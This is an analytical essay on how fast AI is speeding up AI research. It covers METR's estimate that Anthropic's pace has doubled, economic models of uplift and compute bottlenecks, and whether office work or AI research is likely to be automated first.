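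METR's estimate is higher than the earlier figure of 1.7 in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it adds newer, unreleased models. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. He thinks the results from the unreleased models rule this out. The difference matters for forecasts because a single jump brings every later milestone forward by the same few months, whereas a steeper trend brings more distant milestones forward by more.

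A deeper problem is that the index draws on benchmarks, whose designers prefer tasks with answers that are easy to check. Companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers automatically, so models may improve faster on them than on work whose quality can't be judged immediately. METR gives this as one reason its estimate might be too high. Another is that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. But METR also lists reasons the estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had risen again very recently and cases in which the index grew more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

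Measurement is also becoming harder in general because the newest models get close to full marks on many tests. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the same difficulty in METR's tests of public models.

OpenAI's internal data suggest that AI's performance on real research may be improving more slowly than its benchmark scores. The data track the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares OpenAI's figures for real work at the company with forecasts based on benchmark tasks. At an 80% success rate, the real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. The data cover only four months at one company, and growth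 that falls short of a very steep forecast can still be fast. But real projects are messier than benchmark tasks, and an AI has to handle them before it can replace researchers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both the technology and its safety, and describes its progress as strong.

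Outsiders can't settle these questions from METR's evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

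So the doubling is best treated as the judgement of people well placed to know. METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic had earlier published a lower figure than METR's, even though a company about to sell shares to the public might benefit from appearing to progress quickly.

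### What Anthropic had told the public

Anthropic published that lower figure in its August 2026 risk report, writing that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the overall factor was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

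METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR also concluded that the public version of the report understated the acceleration. That version gave the figure only as "less than 2", which is accurate for the actual value of 1.97 but could have led readers to guess a much lower number, such as 1.3.

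Company statements also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, when describing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said AI's contribution was well short of a sustained doubling of the company's pace. Seven months later, METR estimated that the pace had doubled, mostly because of AI. A company's latest public document may be a model generation or two behind what its researchers are using.

### Why a twelvefold gain can double the pace

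METR got much larger numbers when it asked Anthropic's staff how much AI helped them. In informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was double their estimate from a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If people are working 12 times as fast, it seems odd that the company is improving its models only twice as fast.

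Uplift is how many times more productive a worker is with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in a stated earlier period. An uplift of 12 produces a much smaller acceleration, because several other things also limit progress.

Some of the difference may be exaggeration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because one person's gains don't translate directly into gains for a whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

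METR has reason to distrust such answers because of a trial it ran in early 2025, which randomly assigned whether open-source programmers could use AI on each task. They worked about 20% more slowly with AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is now out of date, since the programmers were using far weaker models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already discussed newer data on how AI speeds programmers up, and by November METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. But the trial still shows that skilled people can misjudge whether AI is speeding up their work or slowing it down.

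Even if every employee were right about the tasks they do with AI, the rest of their work would limit how much more they could produce. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 20 hours on other work, such as choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI made the coding instant, the same work would take 20 hours, so the researcher could at most double their output. To produce 12 times as much, they would have to finish a week's work in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Even with instant coding, AI would have to make the other work six times as fast.

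### Eight times as much code

Researchers can partly escape this limit by changing how they work. If writing code takes almost no effort, they can replace some of their thinking with code, for example by building an extra test instead of debating whether an idea is worth trying.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much AI increases researchers' output from a figure in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI did nothing for the rest. In the Cobb–Douglas model, a standard economic model of production, output is then the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the amount of other work. Eight times as much code therefore gives √8, or about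 2.8, times the output.

The model allows code to replace other work, but less and less effectively as the amount of code grows. Kwa also tried versions in which code was a better or worse replacement, and the answer hardly changed. If code is a poor replacement, researchers would move their time to other tasks, so they could write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free a great deal of time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, so part of the eightfold rise would come from those extra hours rather than from AI.

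The weak point of this estimate is code quality, because AI tends to write more lines than people do for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.8 leaves about 4.4 times as much useful code and lowers the uplift to 2.1. Researchers also ask AI for convenient extras they would not have written by hand. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that the real increase in code could be nearer 2.5 times, which would make the uplift only about 1.6.

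Anthropic's code output reached 2.5 times the old level by the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, and its code seems unlikely to have become three times as wordy in six months. Kwa's overall estimate of about 2.5 is therefore reasonable for the spring of 2026. The estimate leaves out any help AI gave with choosing experiments or interpreting results, and the models have improved since.

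### From researchers' speed to the pace of progress

Even a true 12-fold uplift in all of a researcher's work would not make AI progress 12 times as fast, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Researchers need compute as well as time, so even if they think of ten times as many experiments, they can't run ten times as many on the same share of the company's chips. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so methods improve in proportion to the square root of researchers' speed. Under that assumption, researchers who work twelve times as fast improve methods about 3.5 times as fast.

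Better models come from both better methods and larger training runs, and METR found that training compute was not growing faster than before. If methods and training compute each provided half of the earlier progress, the new pace is the average of 3.5 and 1, or about 2.2 times the old one. The table applies the same calculation to other values of uplift.

| Researchers' speed with AI | Improvement of methods | Overall progress |
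|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 2.8 times (Kwa's basic model) | 1.7 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast |
| 12 times (Anthropic staff polls) | 3.5 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |

An uplift of 2 would have raised the overall pace by only about a fifth, so anyone who mistakes METR's doubling for an uplift of 2 will greatly underestimate how much AI is helping researchers.

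Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates that Anthropic's staff would now need an uplift of roughly 10 for the company to progress twice as fast. She is very unsure of the figure but notes that it is close to the 12 in the polls.

The match is encouraging but doesn't confirm either number. Nobody has publicly measured the weights in her calculation. If experimental compute mattered twice as much as labour, an uplift of 12 would make methods improve only 2.3 times as fast, and overall progress would be about 1.6 times as fast. The polls could also be far too high and METR's estimate roughly right for other reasons. The calculation does show that a report of 12 and a measurement of 2 can both be true, so neither is a good reason to reject the other.

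### The AI Futures Project's 1.7

Forecasting RSI requires knowing how much of the acceleration comes from AI, because only that part compounds. If a company speeds up because it hired better managers, that speedup won't grow with each new model. Lifland and colleagues use METR's two main numbers, a doubling of the pace and an AI share of about 80%, to estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast.

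Accelerations from separate causes usually multiply. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling in that sense, it speeds up progress by a factor of 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74, which rounds to the project's figure. All the other causes together contribute 2 to the power of 0.2, or 1.15, bringing the total to 2. Adding the shares instead would give a factor of 1.8 for AI, because a doubling is an increase of 1 and 80% of that is 0.8.

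The result depends much more on the inputs than on the choice of method. With an AI share of 80%, METR's lower figure of 1.3 would give a result of about 1.2, and its upper figure of 3 would give 2.4. The 80% share is a guess, and if it were 60%, the AI-driven factor for a doubling would be 1.5.

Like the doubling, the 1.7 figure describes the pace of progress, not uplift. In the simple calculation above, AI would have to make researchers work almost six times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

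The estimate surprised the forecasters. Even the most aggressive version of the model they had used less than three months earlier gave less than a 4% chance of so large an AI-driven acceleration by November 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a factor of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to Zvi. The surprise is a reason to forecast faster automation, and the AI Futures Project did bring its dates forward sharply. It is also a reason to doubt the measurement somewhat, particularly since most of the evidence for it is missing. Anyone using 1.7 in a forecast should therefore also try 1.2 and 2.4.

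### Research taste

According to Anthropic's April statement, AI helped mostly with engineering and much less with research judgement. If that is still true, AI is more likely to automate white-collar work before it can improve itself, since most office jobs don't require research judgement.

Lifland and colleagues estimated AI's research taste indirectly. They kept only the runs of their forecasting model in which AI was making progress go 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. In the median case, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September.

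That is inferred from the measured pace of progress, not from a test of AI's judgement. If METR's estimate is too high, or if something other than better taste caused the acceleration, AI's taste could be well below that level.

A median researcher's taste would also fall short of what a company needs from its senior staff. Senior staff have to decide which problems to pursue for the next year, and they may not learn whether an idea from small experiments works in a large model until after a very expensive training run.

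### What researchers still do

Breaking AI research into smaller tasks helps show where people are still needed. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations, but its description of computer researchers is too vague to be much use here, with tasks as broad as analysing problems and developing solutions involving computers. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the stages of a research project.

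One category is operations, which includes watching a training run for problems and restoring it when something goes wrong, keeping large groups of chips working, and keeping the finished model available to customers. Epoch AI separately lists decisions that depend on taste, such as whether to try a promising training recipe at full scale. An AI might write all the code for that recipe and run every small test, while a person still decides whether to commit the money.

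Epoch AI also rates how far AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large pieces of the work, but a person directs it closely and fits the pieces together. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. Epoch AI calls its ratings subjective, but the scale is useful because it shows whether AI has only reduced the human work in a job or removed the need for people altogether.

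Anthropic has used a similar scale on its own research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that by August 2026 Claude had reached level 4 in 26% of the work the company measured, up from less than 1% in February. It had not reached level 5 in any area. In more than 90% of the work, Claude was at least a collaborator. About 30,000 AI agents were working at the same time on the company's most-used internal platform.

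The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is fast, but the remaining 74% may not follow at the same rate, because companies automate the easiest tasks first. Level 4 still requires human supervision, and with 30,000 agents at work, the supervisors' attention could become the limit. If each task needs an hour of human checking, a company can't complete more tasks than it has hours of checking available, however fast the agents work. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no standard way to produce such ratings, and that using AI to grade AI's work carries its own risk.

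The list of tasks will also change. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo on the main results, which AI researchers might not need if they share information in some other way. Changes like this tend to keep people employed in offices, but in AI research they could also remove the need for people sooner than the list suggests, because some tasks exist only so that humans can follow the work.

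The most important human tasks are probably deciding what to scale up, handling unfamiliar failures in large training runs, and making the final judgement of whether a result is real. This fits METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Many other white-collar jobs depend on similar abilities, since managers and lawyers also have to act on incomplete information and take responsibility for expensive mistakes. Progress on the last parts of AI research may therefore also bring soft AGI closer.

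As of December 2026, AI research has probably not reached parity on Cotra's scale. If the AI Futures Project's figure is right, Anthropic would slow to about 60% of its present pace without AI. Claude could keep writing code and running experiments for a while without people, but based on METR's evidence, it could not yet advance the most important research alone, as the SAR threshold requires.

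## Judging whether office work or AI research is easier to automate

AI falls short of both thresholds partly because it loses track of what matters in long projects and often fails to notice its own mistakes. Office work and AI research also each require abilities that the other doesn't, and which threshold AI reaches first depends on which of those abilities it gains first.

### The case that office work goes first

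Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this case in 2025, as researchers at Epoch AI, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. R&D is research and development of every kind, from drugs to software. Together with the point about research taste, which other writers stress more than they do, the case has four premises:

1. Much office work is routine, so AI can do it without unusual judgement.
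2. AI research depends on judgement about which ideas are worth trying, and AI is worse at that than at writing code.
3. Automating ordinary work is worth far more money than automating research, so AI companies will aim for it.
4. Fully automating a researcher's job takes nearly every skill that other office jobs need.

If the claim about skills is true, any AI that can fully replace researchers can also replace most office workers. Soft AGI would then arrive before fully automated research or at the same time.

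Erdil and Barnett estimate that the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so an AI that can do ordinary jobs has a much larger market than one that can only do research. They also attribute roughly 20% of US labour productivity growth from 1988 to 2022 to R&D. Productivity grew by about 1.9% a year over that period, with private and public R&D each contributing about 0.2 percentage points. More and better equipment accounts for about half of the growth, and much of the rest came from things like better management and the spread of know-how.

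One objection is that such statistics miss much of the value of research, because discoveries benefit people who never paid for them. Erdil and Barnett reply by assuming, as an extreme case, that R&D drives all the productivity growth that extra equipment and labour can't explain. Even then, 1% more research spending would raise output by only about 0.3%, half as much as 1% more labour would.

That answers the objection about value, but AI research is economically unusual. A company that trains a better model can sell it, so it keeps more of the benefit than a typical research laboratory does. The better model also makes every later job cheaper to automate. Critics of the essay note that a company automating office tasks one by one gives up the chance to build AI researchers who could automate thousands of them. A company could sensibly start with AI research, the smaller market, to have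 a better product for office work, the larger one. The 20% figure is good evidence about where AI will eventually earn most of its money, but weak evidence about what it will automate first.

Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to take over a large share of the general workforce before it can fully take over R&D. Their main example is the medical scientist. Of the 14 tasks they took from the O\*NET database for that job, they judged that only 6 needed abstract reasoning alone, and only one of those was among the five most important. The other 8 tasks included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and it classified much of the work as needing either a physical presence or complex computer use.

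AI researchers don't prepare tissue samples, so much of this evidence doesn't apply to them. But they do have to coordinate with colleagues, operate awkward software and keep a complicated project on course for months. When Erdil and Barnett discuss AI research, they mostly argue that a shortage of compute would limit the speedup from automating it, which is separate from whether AI can replace the researchers. The essay is therefore much better evidence that AI will automate office work before science than that it will automate office work before AI research.

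In a recorded conversation about their forecasts, Erdil and Barnett also give a reason to doubt that routine jobs are easy to automate. They discuss Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI often struggles with things people find effortless. Erdil suggests, as a rule of thumb, that AI can fairly easily overtake people at skills in which they differ enormously, such as chess, because evolution probably never optimised those skills. AI will have more trouble matching people at things nearly everyone does well, such as handling objects or adapting a plan when something goes wrong, because human performance is probably already close to a high limit.

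Talent for research varies enormously between people, whereas almost any employee knows when to ask the manager. Under Erdil's rule, this difference might make research easier for AI than office work. His argument holds only if researchers also need the ordinary abilities, so it depends mostly on that claim about skills.

Erdil's timelines now look too long. In that conversation he expected AI that could do any remote job in about 30 years. He considered revenue a better indicator than success in mathematics, and in 2023 he had guessed that leading laboratories might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year within a decade. OpenAI alone reached about $50 billion in three years. This is a good reason to discount his timelines, but not the order in which he expected office work and AI research to be automated, because customers were paying for help with ordinary work.

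### The case that AI research goes first

AI companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. According to SemiAnalysis, it has worked best where a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. Much of AI research has this advantage. If an AI proposes a cheaper way to run a model, the company can try it and measure the cost the same day. Nobody can tell so quickly whether a marketing plan or a difficult conversation with an employee worked.

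Even in AI research, only some results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with making finished models run efficiently and perform better. They expect it to help less with designing new architectures (the basic structures of models), because checking a new architecture takes far more resources. They also summarise test results that Anthropic and OpenAI published with their models in the first half of 2026. The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solved few of the complex debugging problems.

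Research taste is harder to test, but some evidence suggests it is improving. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. This weakens the premise that judgement will hold research back for long. But a model that makes good decisions within a project may still be poor at choosing next year's projects.

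AI research also tolerates failure better than most office work. If an AI has a hundred ideas and one is excellent, the company can keep that one and discard the rest, though it will have used compute to test them all. An accountant who gets 99 tax returns wrong can't make up for it with one excellent return.

The laboratories have the data too, since they own their code and the records of their experiments, including unpublished failures. A bank has similar records of its own work, but an AI company would need the bank's permission to train on them. AI researchers are also much better at recognising bad AI research than bad insurance underwriting.

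AI companies also have a motive to automate their own research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Asianet Newsable's *Google Eyes $1.5B Investment In AI Coding Startup* reports that when Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to found a company that would automate scientific experiments, he and his colleagues planned to start with machine-learning research before moving on to fields such as clean energy and drug discovery. Critics of the essay add that the first AI workers may be expensive to run, in which case companies would use them where salaries are highest, and few employees earn more than AI researchers.

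AI laboratories can also automate their own research without waiting for outside customers to adopt anything. The title of one online post, *I think the gap between AI R&D being 99% automatable and being actually automated will be approximately one day*, is an extreme version of this claim. The discussion contrasts AI research with conveyancing, the legal work of transferring property, which software could do almost entirely but people still do. This advantage mainly speeds up adoption, but it also indirectly improves the AI's ability, because a laboratory that uses its own AI every day quickly discovers what to fix.

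### Narrow and broad capabilities

These advantages might make AI much better at AI research without making it much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by dividing AI capability into narrow capability, which helps AI find better methods for building AI, and broad capability, which makes it useful in the rest of the economy. Better methods raise both, but only narrow capability helps find more of them. AI can therefore keep improving at AI research, and even do so faster and faster, while its broad capability falls far behind.

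How far office work automation lags behind AI research automation depends on how much of each improvement in methods carries over to AI's broad capability. Suppose methods improve by 10% a month and half of that carries over, so AI gets 5% better at office work each month. Then AI takes over the research, and methods start improving by 20% a month. If half still carries over, AI gets 10% better at office work each month. If only a fifth carries over, AI gets 4% better each month, which is slower than before it took over the research.

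In this example, progress in office work speeds up only if more than a quarter of each improvement still passes through. More generally, the pace of research has to rise proportionally more than the pass-through falls. Cunningham and colleagues call the change in pass-through a "superelasticity", because it is the percentage change in an elasticity when methods improve by 1%. To conclude that office abilities will accelerate too, we have to add it to the ordinary condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

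The pass-through could fall because of a lack of data. Larger training runs might be enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, a well-defined task of a kind computers often do well, but not enough for it to learn work that nobody has recorded. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. They expect it to bring rapid progress in software, games and mathematics, but slow progress in messier fields.

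They also call the clean split a strong simplification. Many offices can use better coding and mathematics, and an AI trying only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn on the job from a few examples. That alone could turn narrow progress into broad progress very quickly.

The evidence on pass-through is mixed. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily with compute over a huge range, which suggests that pass-through isn't falling. But because the index is biased towards checkable tasks, it could easily miss a slowdown in the rest of office work. The large study of text-based job tasks by Mertens and colleagues is more reassuring, since it found AI improving a little at many tasks at once. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* likewise describes AI as getting better at many things rather than superhuman at a few. AI performance in coding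 and mathematics has nevertheless moved well ahead of performance in other fields.

If the pass-through persists, a company that automates its research should soon be able to automate most office work, and any negative gap would be short. If the pass-through falls sharply, the negative gap could last for years.

### One training environment at a time

Whether the pass-through holds up depends partly on how companies give their models new skills. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI becomes good at what it can practise, and that companies now build the opportunities for practice one by one. They do this with training environments, which are simulated workplaces containing software, tasks and a grader.

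Erdil and Barnett left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, which builds such environments for coding, so they have a commercial interest in the broad automation they predict. Mechanize says one engineer spends about a week on each task, and most of the effort goes into the grader. An early version of the grader might fail a model for not using a particular name in its code when the instructions never mentioned that name. The engineer also has to study many attempts to check that the model fails because it lacks an ability and not because the task is unfair.

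At that rate, Mechanize's staff of about 35 could build at most 1,800 tasks a year, or fewer than two for each occupation in O\*NET. Other companies build environments too, and AI already does part of the work. Still, AI companies could hardly cover the whole economy this way unless training a model on one task also made it better at others.

AI companies are spending a lot on training environments. Epoch AI cites a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Barber and Denain, draws on interviews with 18 people in the business. It reports that mathematics and coding came first, but that demand was growing quickly for environments in which models file reports, work on spreadsheets and use Salesforce, a program for managing customer records.

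This way of building skills gives two reasons to think office work is easier to automate. Companies are training models directly on office tasks, so soft AGI doesn't depend on a research breakthrough. Routine jobs also offer far more practice than senior research does. A model can process thousands of invoices in a day and immediately learn which ones it got wrong, while a head of research may wait months to learn whether a single large training run was a good idea.

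The same facts also support the opposite case, because AI research is only one of hundreds of fields of office work. Reed points out that the internet contains plenty of writing about most jobs but few records of people doing them. Code is the main exception, since the text is the work itself. No comparable public archive shows how people negotiate a contract or raise money from investors. If he is right, a company could automate AI research and still need years of work with other businesses before its AI could do the jobs there.

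Automated researchers might get around this by simulating the missing practice. Reed doubts this would work, because the researchers couldn't tell whether success in the simulation meant success outside it. Some of the information doesn't exist yet, since nobody knows what customers will pay for until someone offers it to them.

A better solution would be AI that learns on the job, as new employees do. Reed replies that researchers would need a wide range of real problems to develop such a method. This seems the weakest part of his argument, because AI companies have their own lawyers, accountants and sales staff. Reed accepts that Anthropic can learn some legal, marketing and communications work by being its own customer. AI companies also have many business customers, some of whom would probably share data in return for a better product. People learn new jobs without thousands of graded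 attempts, so learning this way is possible in principle.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the current practice of training models beforehand to use Excel is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't. He may be right about hard AGI, but a large enough collection of separately trained skills might still amount to soft AGI.

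### Software engineering as a test case

Software engineering is a white-collar job and also a large part of AI research, so both cases involve predictions about it. In *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), the founders of Mechanize predicted that it would be one of the first white-collar jobs to start being automated and one of the last to be fully automated. They expected AI to write nearly all the code soon, with engineers moving on to planning, testing and coordination. They thought companies would stop needing engineers only when AI could do almost everything a person does at a computer, and that by then it would probably have taken over a large share of other white-collar work.

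The first half of that prediction has largely come true at the leading AI companies, where AI writes most of the code. Mechanize tells applicants that they will rarely write code themselves, because people are now too slow at it. They will instead spend their time directing AI agents and judging the results.

But Mechanize still needed its engineers. In August 2026, Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire key staff and license the company's technology, as Dina reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (2026). That is over $40 million per employee, although part of that is for the licence. Google had completed the deal by September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). At least for now, automating most of the coding has raised the value of people who understand what AI still can't do.

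Many of the remaining weaknesses have little to do with programming. Mechanize's engineers look for cases where an agent settles an important design question alone when it should have asked the people affected, or ignores the project's conventions. Erdil and colleagues list other abilities that are hard to grade, such as following a customer's vague instructions and avoiding early decisions that become difficult to reverse. Automatic tests miss many such problems. Reed cites a finding that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a popular coding benchmark.

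AI mastered the checkable part of software engineering first, as the case for AI research predicts. The remaining work looks a lot like ordinary office work, as Erdil and Barnett would expect. The second half of their prediction is still open, because AI hasn't fully replaced software engineers or taken over a large share of other white-collar jobs.

However, AI may not need all of the missing skills to do research. *Software Factories, Light and Dark* describes how code grows faster than anyone's understanding of it, even while every test passes, when AI works alone on large business systems that people have developed for a decade or more. A research experiment may need only a small program that runs for a week and has one user, and ugly code hardly matters if the result is right. The software behind a lab's largest training runs is more like those business systems, but a lab has only a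 few such systems, and its best engineers can watch over them.

The claim that research requires nearly every office skill is therefore too strong for the SAR threshold, since an AI could be a superb researcher and still be bad at dealing with angry customers. But it would have to be superb at research, whereas soft AGI requires only ordinary competence in a great many jobs. Both thresholds require AI that can manage a long project and catch its own errors, the abilities AI most conspicuously lacks today. Once a company develops AI with those abilities, it may not need long to reach either threshold. A short gap therefore seems more likely than a long one, whichever comes first, and office work seems slightly more likely to come first because its standard is so much lower. The main reason to expect otherwise would be a collapse in pass-through.

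### Observations that would separate the two cases

The most useful thing to measure is how well skills transfer between tasks. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra suggests measuring how much training on easily collected data, such as games and simulations, helps AI with messier tasks like booking flights. She adds that good tests are hard to build because outsiders don't know what an AI company has trained its models on. A law firm or an insurer could partly avoid this problem by testing each new model on a private set of its own past assignments.

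| Observation | Favours office work first | Favours AI research first |
|---|---|---|
| New models' results on private office tasks | They improve as fast as coding scores | They stall while coding scores keep rising |
| AI's choice of which research ideas to test at full scale | Senior researchers still choose better | AI's choices turn out as well or better |
| Code that passes automatic tests | Maintainers accept nearly all of it | Maintainers still reject much of it, but research speeds up anyway |
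| Human staff | AI can run ordinary office teams while laboratories still need researchers | Laboratories can work without researchers while office teams still need people |

Spending on training environments is easier to follow but harder to interpret. If AI companies keep buying new environments for every kind of office job, they probably don't expect skills to transfer well. But they may just be eager to sell to offices, which would bring soft AGI closer. A fall in spending would also be ambiguous, unless AI's results on office work kept improving without the purchases.

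Naam found slower progress on OpenAI's real projects, which is an early sign of imperfect transfer. The data come from inside an AI laboratory, where AI should have every advantage, so they give as much reason to doubt the predicted dates of both thresholds as to doubt their order.

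## Estimating the delay from limited compute

An AI that could do everything a laboratory's researchers do would still need chips to test its ideas. If chips were scarce, a company with a million AI researchers might progress only a little faster than before. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the view that AI could rapidly improve itself on existing hardware.

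An AI that processes invoices needs chips to run on, but unlike an AI that does AI research, it doesn't have to train trial models to do its work. A shortage of compute could therefore delay RSI more than soft AGI.

### What the chips are for

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) describes research as combining labour and experimental compute, each of which contributes little without the other. Laboratories also need inference compute to run the AI researchers and training compute for the finished model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that either could run short, and so could human labour if AI can help with only some parts of the research.

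A shortage of inference compute should ease as research succeeds, because better methods reduce the compute needed to run each automated researcher. It is less clear whether they would also ease a shortage of compute for experiments, and most of the dispute is about this question.

### How easily labour replaces compute

Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity production function:

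F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here F is research output, K is experimental compute, and L is research labour from people and AI together. All three are measured relative to today, so K = 1 and L = 10 means the same chips and ten times as much labour. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute today compared with labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other, and ρ is an abbreviation. At σ = 1 the formula divides by zero, so economists use K^γ × L^(1 − γ) instead. This is the Cobb–Douglas model, which is the source of the square roots in Kwa's and Cotra's estimates.

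Suppose the weights are equal and the number of chips is fixed. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and ten times the labour gives 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.8 times the output. Adding more labour shrinks only the 0.5/10 term, so output can never more than double. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and ten times the labour gives (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or 4.3 times the output, and output can grow without limit as labour increases.

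| Research labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

The highest output in the table is less than two and a half times the lowest with ten times the labour, but more than a hundred times the lowest with a thousand times the labour. A forecaster can therefore estimate the date of the RSI threshold without knowing the elasticity very precisely, but can say little about what happens long after it.

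The ceiling of 2 also depends on the elasticity and weights chosen. Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, but with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.8 it is 16. Equal weights can also give implausible results. If a company had today's chips but only one researcher, who thought slowly, most of the chips must be idle, so a thousand more researchers should far more than double its output. Yet with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, they could at most double it. The weights should reflect which input is scarce at the start. Compute has grown much faster than research staff for years, so researchers may have been the scarcer input until AI began to help them. If compute has a weight of only 0.2, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 rises from 2 to 5.

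### Estimates from four laboratories

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that decade. If companies use 2% more compute per employee whenever pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is 2. If they hardly change the amount of compute per employee, it is close to 0, presumably because chips can't do what researchers do.

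They analysed 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and got opposite answers from two versions of the model. When they measured compute as the amount used for research, the elasticity was 2.58, which means labour could easily replace compute. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

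The same history can support both answers. Chips got cheaper and companies used far more compute per employee, which looks like they were substituting compute for labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that a single experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies paid for such experiments anyway, which suggests they had no good alternative.

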